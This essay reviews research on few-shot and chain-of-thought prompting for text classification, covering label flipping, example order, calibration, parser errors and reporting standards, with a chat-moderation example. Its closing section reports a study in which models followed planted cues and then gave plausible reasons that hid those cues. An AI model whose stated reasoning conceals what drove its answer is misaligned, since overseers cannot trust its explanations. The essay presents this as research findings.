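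When the labels in the examples were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the flipped labels every time would have brought it to about 10%. The largest PaLM model, from Google, fell to 31%. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing. Yet GPT-3 had done well with meaningless labels in the experiments of Pan and colleagues, so it could apparently learn what a symbol stood for but not override what a word already meant.

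Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never dropped below chance, even though it learned the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" better than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on word meaning more than its ability to learn from pairs. This can't be true of all instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions.

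A score below chance is good evidence that a model followed the pairs, but a score above chance is much harder to interpret. A model that keeps answering "positive" may still be able to learn a new rule, just as a person who saw "I loved every minute" labelled "negative" 16 times might understand the pattern but decide that the labels were mistakes.

### What newer models do

These experiments used models that are long out of date. Since 2025, several groups have repeated parts of the experiments, mostly on small open models.

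In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) ran the random-label experiment on 16 of the original datasets, using seven newer models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy varied a lot with the share of correct labels, contrary to what Min and colleagues had found. When only a quarter of the labels were correct, adding examples made the models worse. Sensitivity to labels therefore no longer requires a large model, and a size threshold from 2023 is a poor guide to current models.

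They also reversed the labels and scored the answers against the reversed labels. All seven models gained from the demonstrations, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence of learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can gain without learning the reversed rule. On a two-label task, a model that gets 70% right without demonstrations scores 30% against the reversed labels. If the demonstrations only make it guess at random, its score rises to 50%, a gain of 20 points.

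Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, show how poorly the few-shot gain tracks the effect of the labels. The figures are accuracies against the true labels, with eight demonstrations in the few-shot prompts:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
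| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On duplicate questions, the model gained 38 points from correct demonstrations and 31 from demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. Almost none of that 31-point gain can be due to learning the rule from the pairs. On hate speech, reversing the labels lowered the score by 13 points, so the pairing of texts with labels clearly influenced the answers, even though the gain from correct demonstrations was only 0.4 points and could suggest that the examples had no effect.

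Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels, and cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero as support. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and its reverse, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies are the real evidence, and they show that the model followed the reversed examples about half the time on film reviews.

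Why half? Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer an answer for three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They measured a margin, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words push the same way. With reversed labels they push in opposite directions:

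$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{reversed}} = R - P$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows word meaning. For Qwen3-4B, the natural margin was 5.4 and $R$ was about 2.9, which leaves about 2.5 for $P$. With reversed labels, the two parts oppose each other, so the margin is $R - P$, or about 0.4, and the model is close to undecided. Accuracy can therefore be near 50% even when the demonstrations have a strong effect, because the effect of word meaning nearly cancels it.

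Gao and Gao also traced how these models use the pairs when the labels are arbitrary. Parts of the network store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. Later parts compare the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the matching label. Gao and Gao checked this by transplanting internal signals between prompts that differed in a single sentence or label, which provides direct evidence that the pairing affects the answer.

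More examples do not reliably get a model to follow reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, even when the prompt held as many demonstrations as the experiment allowed. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar failure on a navigation task with "yes" and "no" swapped. Fine-tuning worked much better on that task, so the reversed version was learnable from examples.

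### A new name or a new rule?

Meaningless labels are a limited test of learning. A model that labels film reviews "foo" and "bar" has learned from the examples which word stands for praise, but it already knew the difference between praise and complaint. Pan and colleagues concede that learning such labels might count as an advanced form of task recognition.

Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, used artificial rules instead. Each item had seven or eight attributes with the values low, medium or high, and the label depended on a hidden combination of a few of them. The prompt held 100 or 200 examples, enough to determine the rule uniquely. Four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters labelled between 67% and 83% of new items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When asked for the rule, the models stated it correctly only 0% to 6% of the time. They typically listed nearly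 every attribute as relevant.

The labels had no familiar meanings, so the models' accuracy suggests that they learned something from the pairs. They may have relied on a rough similarity to earlier examples, or on a rule that they could apply but not state. People also classify things by criteria they can't put into words, so a model that fails to state the rule may still have found it, though accuracy alone doesn't show that it did. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model to do both tasks, and it reached about 97% on each.

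There is little evidence on stronger models. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models on a task that requires using a structure shown only in the prompt. Many did markedly better than open models, though none solved it completely. Newer models have since overtaken these models, and the task was not text classification. Today's best models may not behave like the small ones on reversed labels.

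### Blue and green messages

The moderator could run these three tests on the chat. The first removes the definition of a threat from the prompt and asks only for "blue" or "green". The demonstrations label threats "blue" and other messages "green", and the test uses equal numbers of threats and other messages. The second test swaps the colours. The third uses the real labels but reverses them, so that the parking message is labelled "not a threat" and the haircut message is labelled "threat".

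| Demonstrations | Accuracy | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | About 50% both ways round | No sign that the model used the pairs |
| Colours | High both ways round | The model learned from the pairs which colour means "threat" |
| Colours | High one way, low the other | The model associates a colour with one class, perhaps green with safety |
| Real labels reversed, true answer key | Well below 50% | The pairs outweigh the meaning of the labels |
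| Real labels reversed, true answer key | About 50% | The pairs and the meaning roughly cancel out, or the model is confused |
| Real labels reversed, true answer key | Nearly as high as with correct labels | The meaning wins, or the model treats the examples as mistakes |

In the first version the right answer for "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" is "green", and after the swap it is "blue". Two demonstrations are too few for this test. If the parking message is blue and the haircut message is green, blue could mean a threat, a message that says "you", or a message that mentions a day of the week. To rule out the other meanings, the examples should include jokes addressed to "you" and real threats that mention no day.

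High accuracy with both colour assignments would still only show that the model had learned new names for a familiar distinction. To test whether it can learn a new rule, the moderator could demonstrate the rule from the previous section, where blue marks a message that states a condition, without explaining it in the prompt. The demonstrations would need to include threats and harmless messages in both colours, because otherwise a model could score well by spotting threats.

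### The controls that a claim of adaptation needs

The zero-shot prompt in the comparison should already list the labels, define them and fix the answer format. Otherwise the gain includes the effect of information that a sentence of instruction could have supplied. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested Llama-3.2-1B with four animal labels. Eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised the probability of the correct label from 0.2% to 56%, but accuracy, measured by comparing the permitted labels with each other, fell from 95% to 78%. An evaluator who parsed written answers instead would probably have recorded a large gain, because without demonstrations the model hardly ever produces a permitted label.

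A few-shot condition with random labels then splits the gain:

$$A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{zero}} = (A_{\text{correct}} - A_{\text{random}}) + (A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{zero}})$$

If the model from the start of this section scored 80% with random labels, 10 points of its 14-point gain would have come without correct pairing, and the other 4 would depend on it. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* proposes measuring how much correct labels contribute by dividing the part of the gain that depends on them by the whole gain. Here that gives 4/14, or 0.29. The ratio is unreliable when the gain is close to zero, as on the hate-speech data above. It can also overstate the contribution of correct labels, because random labels may mislead a model that uses them.

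The evaluator should shuffle the existing labels among the demonstrations instead of drawing new ones, so that each label's count is the same in both conditions. Label counts strongly affect accuracy. When all eight demonstrations had the same label, the six models Liu tested classified at most 12% of the items from the other class correctly. With random labels on the four-animal task, accuracy was still between 46% and 73%, compared with 25% for guessing.

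Demonstrations can change how often a model gives each answer without making it better at telling the classes apart, so errors should be counted separately for each label. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification*, tested models on Turkish phrases in which a verb loses its literal meaning, as in "give inspiration" for "inspire". Of 147 sentences, 49 contained such a phrase. With zero-shot prompting, Llama 3.1 8B missed all 49 and raised 3 false alarms. With one example per label for each verb, it mostly switched from answering "no" to answering "yes". It then missed only 6 phrases but raised 61 false alarms, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 54%.

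With a fuller set of demonstrations, GPT-OSS-20B did get better at separating the classes, as its misses fell from 46 to 7 while its false alarms rose from 3 to 16. But Karakaş and Şimşek did not test random labels, so the improvement could still come from recognizing a distinction the model already knew.

A claim that the model learned the task from the examples also needs a test with meaningless labels, assigned both ways round, and no description of the task. Accuracy depends on which examples the prompt contains and on their order, so all of these comparisons need more than one set of demonstrations. Pan and colleagues drew a new set for every test item so that the result would not depend on one lucky choice.

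## Choosing, ordering and counting the examples

A moderator with 100 labelled messages can build about nine billion five-shot prompts, counting different orders of the same five messages as different prompts. A published "five-shot accuracy" often comes from only one prompt. A second evaluator with the same model, test items and 100 messages would almost certainly draw a different prompt and get a different score.

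In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) drew ten sets of four film reviews to use as prompt examples and tried every order of each set on a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, which is close to guessing, to 93.4%.

### Frequent, recent and common labels

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this spread to the labels. The model was more likely to choose labels that appeared often in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common words. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, so in this case a label's position had more effect than its frequency. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Adding a single example to the prompt lowered average accuracy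 on DBPedia from 36.0% to 25.9%. Zhao and colleagues attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's label.

A model with these biases may still be able to tell the classes apart. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability above 50% for many negative reviews. With a cut-off of 68% instead of 50%, it would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

The correction that Zhao and colleagues propose, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the test item with a text that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should give "N/A" equal probabilities for "Positive" and "Negative", but with one two-shot prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The evaluator then divides each label's probability for the real item by its probability for the empty one:

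$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid D, x)}{P(y \mid D, \text{N/A})}$$

Here $D$ is the instruction and the demonstrations, and $x$ is the item. Suppose a four-shot prompt for the chat ends with two threats, and when the item is "N/A", the model gives "threat" a probability of 0.70 and "not a threat" 0.30. For the spoiler message, it gives 0.60 and 0.40, so the uncorrected decision is "threat". Dividing gives 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "threat" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "not a threat", so the corrected decision is "not a threat". With two labels, this is the same as raising the cut-off for "threat" from 0.50 to 0.70. The formula resembles the one from Holtzman and colleagues, but here the demonstrations stay in the prompt for both measurements, so the division also removes the bias they introduce.

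Calibration raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points, but it needs access to label probabilities. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* points out that it also assumes every label should be equally likely when the input has no content. In a chat where 5 in 100 messages are threats, a model should favour "not a threat" before it sees a message. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) describes two later versions. One replaces "N/A" with random strings typical of the task's own texts, and the other estimates the bias from a batch of real, unlabelled items.

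The bias towards frequent labels also appears in models released after GPT-3. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example images of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. The rate at which the models predicted malignancy rose almost linearly with the number of malignant examples in the prompt. When the proportion of malignant examples differed between patients with light and dark skin, the models also predicted malignancy at different rates for the two groups. The study used images rather than text, and newer models may show less of this bias.

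Following the label counts in a prompt can help a model if the examples reflect how common each label is in the real data, and Xu and colleagues recommend matching the two. This is hard to do in a short prompt. If 5 in 100 messages are threats, a matched prompt needs 20 examples to include a single threat. A prompt with four threats and four harmless messages illustrates both labels much better, but may lead the model to flag too many people.

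### The same examples in another order

Four examples can appear in 24 orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 0.1 and 175 billion parameters. On film reviews, some orders scored over 85% and others about 50%. The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on that task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, but its standard deviation was still 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

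No order was good for all models. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller one. The rankings of the 24 orders for the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. A fixed order of examples, like a fixed layout, may therefore suit one model better than another by luck.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every item the same label. Calibration raised accuracy considerably in a two-shot test, but results still varied a lot from order to order. Lu and colleagues also developed a way to pick an order without labelled data. The model invents some items, and the evaluator keeps the order that makes the model's labels for those items most evenly spread. This improved accuracy by a relative 13% over eleven tasks, but it would suit rare labels such as "threat" poorly, because their correct spread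 is uneven.

Newer models vary much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 nano, on ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Every classification prompt held two examples of each label. Across all tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when they reordered a set and 2.3 points when they replaced it. GPT-5 nano's accuracy varied no less than that of the small open models, with standard deviations of 2.3 points for order and 2.0 for choice of examples.

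With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, two evaluators who drew different examples could easily report accuracies three points apart for the same model. Many published gains from new prompting methods are three points or less.

The size of the order effect depends on the task and on the number of examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion, reports that order mattered most in two-label tasks with few examples, and that the effect shrank quickly as the prompt grew. Lu and colleagues had found no such reduction with GPT-2. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), reordering the examples changed at most 0.5% of the answers that two Gemini models gave to school mathematics problems, but 32% to 54% of their answers to programming tasks. The study attributes the difference to the many equivalent ways of writing a program. Classification tasks, like the mathematics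 problems, have one right answer, but an example can more easily change the decision when a message is borderline.

### Labelled data behind the prompt

An evaluator who knows that prompts differ will naturally try several and keep the best, which requires labelled items. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders of the examples, scored each on a separate labelled set, and chose the best. In classification, the chosen order's test accuracy was 99% of what the best order could achieve, and about 250 labelled items were enough to make the choice. Choosing a prompt with eight examples this way therefore uses over 250 labels.

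*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) calls this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the evaluator has only the examples and must use them both to fill the prompt and to choose it. Perez and colleagues tested two standard ways of doing this.

Cross-validation hides one example at a time. With five labelled messages, the evaluator puts four in the prompt, asks the model to label the fifth, and records the probability it gives to the correct label. After five rounds, each message has been the hidden one once. For each candidate prompt the evaluator computes

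$$\text{CV} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other examples})$$

and keeps the prompt with the lowest value. Minimum description length instead goes through the examples in order and predicts each from the ones before it:

$$\text{MDL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } i-1)$$

The name comes from data compression. With logarithms to base 2, each term is the number of bits needed to send the correct label to someone who has the same model and has already received the earlier labels. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.9 takes about 0.15. If the labels take few bits to send with a given prompt, that prompt contains some information about the task.

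Perez and colleagues used both methods to choose among an average of 12 wordings for each of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. The prompts had five examples, and the researchers averaged over all 120 orders. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the prompt that did best on held-out data. They beat the average prompt only slightly more than half the time (about 56% with cross-validation, for most model sizes). With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. The researchers report the same pattern for three classification tasks.

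This is not surprising with so little data. A prompt that is right 70% of the time will label all five hidden messages correctly about one time in six, making it look as good as a perfect prompt.

A score obtained by tuning on hundreds of labels therefore doesn't show what a model can do with five. Perez and colleagues argue that it should be compared with scores from methods that train on all the labelled data, including the items used for tuning. Such methods can be hard to beat. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (Bezerra and Amancio, 2026) tested how well eight open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters could classify why scientific papers cite each other. The best prompts reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 on one dataset and 0.76 on the other. Much smaller models that the researchers fine-tuned on the training data reached 0.70 and 0.85.

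*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) reports that optimising the prompt for each model changed which model performed best, and recommends doing this before any comparison meant to guide a practical choice. A company that will tune its prompt anyway needs to know how each model performs after tuning. The evidence is limited because the study anonymised its models and did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the results vary. But the recommendation is compatible with Perez and colleagues' point as long as the evaluator describes the result as tuned and says how many labels the tuning used.

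The final score has to come from items that weren't used for tuning. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 automatically edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the items used to guide the editing, but only 5.2 points on new ones.

### Six shot counts on 200 news items

Many evaluators want to know how many examples to use. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tried six counts with five models on 200 items from AG News, where the labels are World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The figures are macro-F1 scores:

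| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

One example raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86. The example showed only one of the four topics, so it can't have taught the model to tell them apart. The model must already have been able to do that, as the random-label experiments would suggest, and the example probably showed it how to answer. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 to 0.64 with two examples. Dwivedi and Soni sort the five models into four types and suggest that a few examples led the 70B model to reason about them instead of naming the topic.

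Before accepting an explanation like this, one should check how the study extracted the labels from the model's replies. Dwivedi and Soni's first parser failed on 19.5% of the 70B model's replies without examples and on 76% with five. With five examples, the model's F1 was 0.26 using that parser and 0.79 using a corrected one. Without the correction, they would have reported a collapse caused mostly by their own software. They recommend publishing the share of replies the parser could not read with every score, and their results strongly support doing so.

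Their explanation of the error conflicts with the paper's own example, though. The faulty parser, as printed, looks for a label's name anywhere in the reply and ignores case. The paper's sample of a reply it failed to parse ends with "I would classify this as: World", and the printed code would have found "World" there. The sample is also longer than the 20 tokens at which the study cut off every reply, so the model could not have reached the label under the stated settings. The cause of the failures is therefore unclear.

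This matters for the corrected scores too, because the new parser returns the first topic name it finds. If a reply about a football club opened with "This article covers a business dispute" and hit the limit before giving an answer, the parser would record "Business" and count the reply as readable. Misread labels could therefore explain some of the drop from 0.91 to 0.64, even though the corrected parser reports no failures at two examples. Reading a few dozen of the raw replies would show whether they do.

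The design also mixes the effect of having few examples with the effect of missing labels, because a prompt with one, two or three examples leaves out at least one of the four labels. A model biased towards the labels in the prompt would do badly with two examples and recover with five, which is roughly what the 70B model did.

The study also used one fixed set of examples for each count, always sorted by topic, so each figure in the table comes from a single draw. Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 2.8 points between example sets on AG News, so chance in the choice of examples probably doesn't explain a fall of 27 points. But their prompts covered every label, and nobody knows how much scores vary between two-example prompts on this task. Smaller differences, such as Llama 4 Scout's better score with two examples than with one or three, could easily be due to which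 examples were in the prompt.

Dwivedi and Soni report significance tests, with $p < 0.0001$ for the 70B model's drop. These tests assess whether the result would hold for other news items. They show that this two-example prompt did worse than no examples, but showing that two examples are worse in general would require testing other pairs.

Bezerra and Amancio handled the problem of missing labels better. One of their datasets has six labels, so they tested a six-shot prompt that covered all of them as well as a three-shot prompt that covered half. One model scored 0.600 with six examples and 0.585 with three, but the test had only 92 items, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also state that $k$ counts all the examples in the prompt. In some other work it counts the examples per label, so without that definition "three-shot" on this dataset could mean 3 examples or 18.

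### Where examples helped and where they did not

Examples greatly improved the scores of two out of three models in a study of German answers about why people take part in a survey. In *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had the models sort 5,072 answers into 22 categories. The few-shot prompt contained one example per category, and the researchers shuffled the order of the examples for every answer. Macro-F1 rose by 0.18 for both open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo. GPT-4o scored around 0.7 with or without examples.

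Part of the gain came from Mistral failing less often to assign exactly one category. The researchers counted these failures as errors, and they fell by almost four fifths. The researchers also left the 22 examples in the test data. These make up under half a percent of the answers, but a few known answers in a small category could noticeably raise the macro-F1. Because survey answers are short, some others may also repeat an example word for word. These effects probably don't account for all of the 0.18 gain, but its exact size is uncertain because the researchers used only one set of examples.

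In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, adding examples to the prompt lowered average accuracy for four of the five Llama models tested. The models judged whether sentences on eight controversial topics argued for a position, argued against it or made no argument. The three-shot prompt for each topic contained one example per label. The 8-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, from 72.0% to 61.9%, while the smallest model improved from 51.8% to 55.1%.

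The results by topic show how much three example sentences can change a model's score. With the examples, Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.2 points on average, but it lost 16 on the minimum wage and gained almost 5 on abortion. Without the minimum wage, its average loss over the other seven topics would be 0.3 points. Either examples are harmful for that topic or the study happened to pick three bad ones, and only testing a second set could show which. The researchers suspect that their examples did not adequately represent the range of arguments. Every prompt also ended with a "No argument" example, so a bias towards the last label would have affected all eight topics.

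The two studies are compatible, because "for" and "against" are familiar labels that need little illustration, whereas "recruiter" and "other survey characteristics" are hard to interpret from their names alone. Examples seem to help most when the instruction leaves something out, and a better instruction can sometimes replace them. On Bezerra and Amancio's larger dataset, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.66 with three demonstrations and bare label names, but 0.74 with no demonstrations and an instruction that gave a definition and an illustrative sentence for each label. The illustrative sentences are also a kind of example, so the definitions may not account for all of the improvement.

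### What to report

An evaluator who reports a few-shot score should say which pool the examples came from, whether they were chosen at random or by hand, and how many there were for each label. The evaluator should also say whether the examples show written reasoning or only labels, since examples with only labels can make a model less likely to reason before it answers. If the evaluator used labelled items to choose the examples, their order or the wording, the report should give the number of those items next to the score.

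The evaluator should then try several sets and several orders, and publish the spread as well as the average. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, set a reasonable early standard. It used five examples by default, chose them to cover the labels, and repeated the process with three sets to measure the variation. *TraceLLM* (2026), on tracing links between software requirements, used five random sets with five runs of each, and found that performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08.

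Evaluators disagree about whether to use the same examples for every test item. Brown and colleagues drew new ones for each item, which averages out lucky and unlucky choices within a single score. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* kept them fixed because someone with only a few labelled examples has to reuse them for every item, and drawing new ones would hide the risk of having a bad set. New draws give a better estimate of how well few-shot prompting works on average. Repeating the test with several different fixed sets also shows how far the score from a single set can fall below that average.

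For the chat, a useful report might read, "We drew 5 sets of 16 examples, 8 per label, at random from 400 messages outside the test set, and tried each set in 4 orders. Mean accuracy was 84%, with a range of 78% to 88%. We used no labelled data to choose between prompts." If the zero-shot prompt scored 80%, a reader could see that examples helped on average but that at least one of the 20 few-shot prompts did worse than the zero-shot prompt.

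## Chain-of-thought prompting: does the gain show reasoning?

Chain-of-thought prompting comes in two forms, both from 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues put written reasoning into the demonstrations. In the moderator's prompt, one might look like this:

```
Message: My mother will murder me when she sees this haircut
Reasoning: The writer expects a scolding. Nobody means to
hurt anyone.
Label: not a threat
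```

A model tends to continue the pattern in the demonstrations, so it writes a line of reasoning about the next message before giving the label. Jason Wei and colleagues found that prompting models this way greatly improved results on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got models to write out steps without any demonstrations by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

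### What the worked examples add

With recent models, the examples seem to help mostly with the format of the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a box, and some also contained worked examples. On GSM8K, the examples appeared to help when the evaluation software took the last number in a reply as the answer, a common method that often misreads boxed answers. When the researchers made the software read the box, the prompt without examples scored higher.

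They then used the corrected parser throughout and tried several ways of choosing eight examples. For strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, adding examples usually gave no better results than the request alone. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" mostly made little difference. Weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and the smallest Llama 3.2, improved with examples, which may explain why the early results looked so different.

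These experiments covered only mathematics. Worked examples could still help with classification, because an example for the chat also shows where to draw the line between a threat and a joke, a kind of judgment that school arithmetic doesn't require.

### Where writing out steps raises accuracy

Suppose a model labels 80% of the chat messages correctly when it answers directly and 86% when it writes out its reasons first. To conclude that reasoning improved the score, we have to assume that the task calls for reasoning, that the written steps influence the label, and that they help because of their content. They might help only because a longer reply gives the model more computation before it produces the label.

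The gains differ greatly between types of task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompting beat direct answering by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average performance was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without one.

Published papers may favour tasks on which a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. These are the average zero-shot accuracies:

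| Type of task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic problems, such as formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Even on knowledge questions, chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly where there was something to calculate. Sprague and colleagues split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the gain. Because the sign could be in the reply, this split depends partly on how the model approached the question.

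To find out where chain-of-thought prompting helps, the researchers tested planning and execution separately. For a school mathematics problem, the model first planned its solution as a short computer program. It then answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it step by step helped much more, and using the interpreter usually helped more still. Written steps seem to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results.

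Individual models differ widely from these averages. On soft reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 8 points, while Qwen 2 7B lost 5. Given these gains and how much models have improved since 2024, it would be wrong to conclude that chains help only with formulas.

### Classification by judgement

The spoiler message requires no calculation. Whether it is a joke depends on its tone and on how trivial the condition is, and most readers see this at once. Evidence from Sprague and colleagues suggests that a chain of thought would make little difference here.

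Guo and colleagues tested this on irony and sarcasm in tweets. The figures are zero-shot macro-F1 scores, in percent, averaged over repeated runs:

| Model | Irony, direct | Irony, chain | Sarcasm, direct | Sarcasm, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 52.2 |
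| Qwen3-8B | 44.0 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 53.0 |

GPT-5.2, the strongest of these models, hardly changed, and its scores on news topics, question types and film reviews also moved by at most 1.2 points. The other models gained or lost far more than the expected point or two. A chain of thought can therefore change scores on judgement tasks substantially, but whether it raises or lowers them depends on the model.

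The largest gains in the table may have little to do with reasoning. Without chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen3-8B labelled only 32% of the sarcasm tweets correctly, whereas random guessing would get about half right. A model can only score that low if it strongly favours the wrong label. Writing a few sentences before answering may have weakened this bias. Error counts for each label would show whether it did.

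### Lower scores on clinical text

In a much larger study, *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompting usually lowered performance. They ran 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. They compared a prompt that asked for the answer alone and forbade any explanation with one that asked for a detailed step-by-step analysis before the result. Both used a temperature of zero.

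Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the overall score of 82 of 95 models. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7, DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 44.8 to 43.3. None of the other 13 models gained more than 2.2 points. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four models with four more pairs of prompts, and chain-of-thought scores were lower every time, so the wording of the original prompts does not explain the drop.

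The overall score is hard to interpret, though. It averages accuracy on classification and similar tasks, F1 on extracting facts from records, and word overlap with a reference text on question answering and summaries. A chain could lower the word overlap by changing how the model phrases its answer. Some of the loss may also come from unreadable replies, since the researchers excluded models from one analysis if they gave a valid response less than 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and several others are also reasoning models, whose direct answers may already contain reasoning. The study therefore doesn't show that chains made 82 models worse at classifying.

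Wu and colleagues also report that weaker models lose more, but they divided each model's loss by its original score, which makes the same loss look bigger for a model that scored low to begin with. In points, their results give an average loss of about 2.4 for the strongest fifth of the models and about 1.7 for the weakest fifth.

They learned more by examining the written reasoning. On three difficult tasks that involved diagnosing patients and predicting deaths, they used OpenAI's o3 to check for claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported. It flagged such claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in about a quarter of those from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. A clinical expert who checked a sample nearly always agreed with the errors o3 had flagged. One recurring mistake was to treat a condition from the patient's past as a current one.

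A chain of thought about a chat message could go wrong in the same way. If the model writes that the sender "has made similar remarks before" when the prompt contains no such remarks, the invented history becomes part of the text it uses to choose a label. A model that answers with only the label can't add such a claim to the text.

### Do the stated reasons change the answer?

If the written steps determine the label, they should mention anything that changes it. In an early test from 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in the few-shot examples that pushed models towards a particular answer. The models followed the cues but gave plausible reasons that did not mention them. In the chat, a similar cue would be a line in the prompt saying that a senior moderator thinks the spoiler message is a threat. The model would switch its label to "threat" and explain that the writer "names a killing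 and a condition for it", though the message contained both before the switch.

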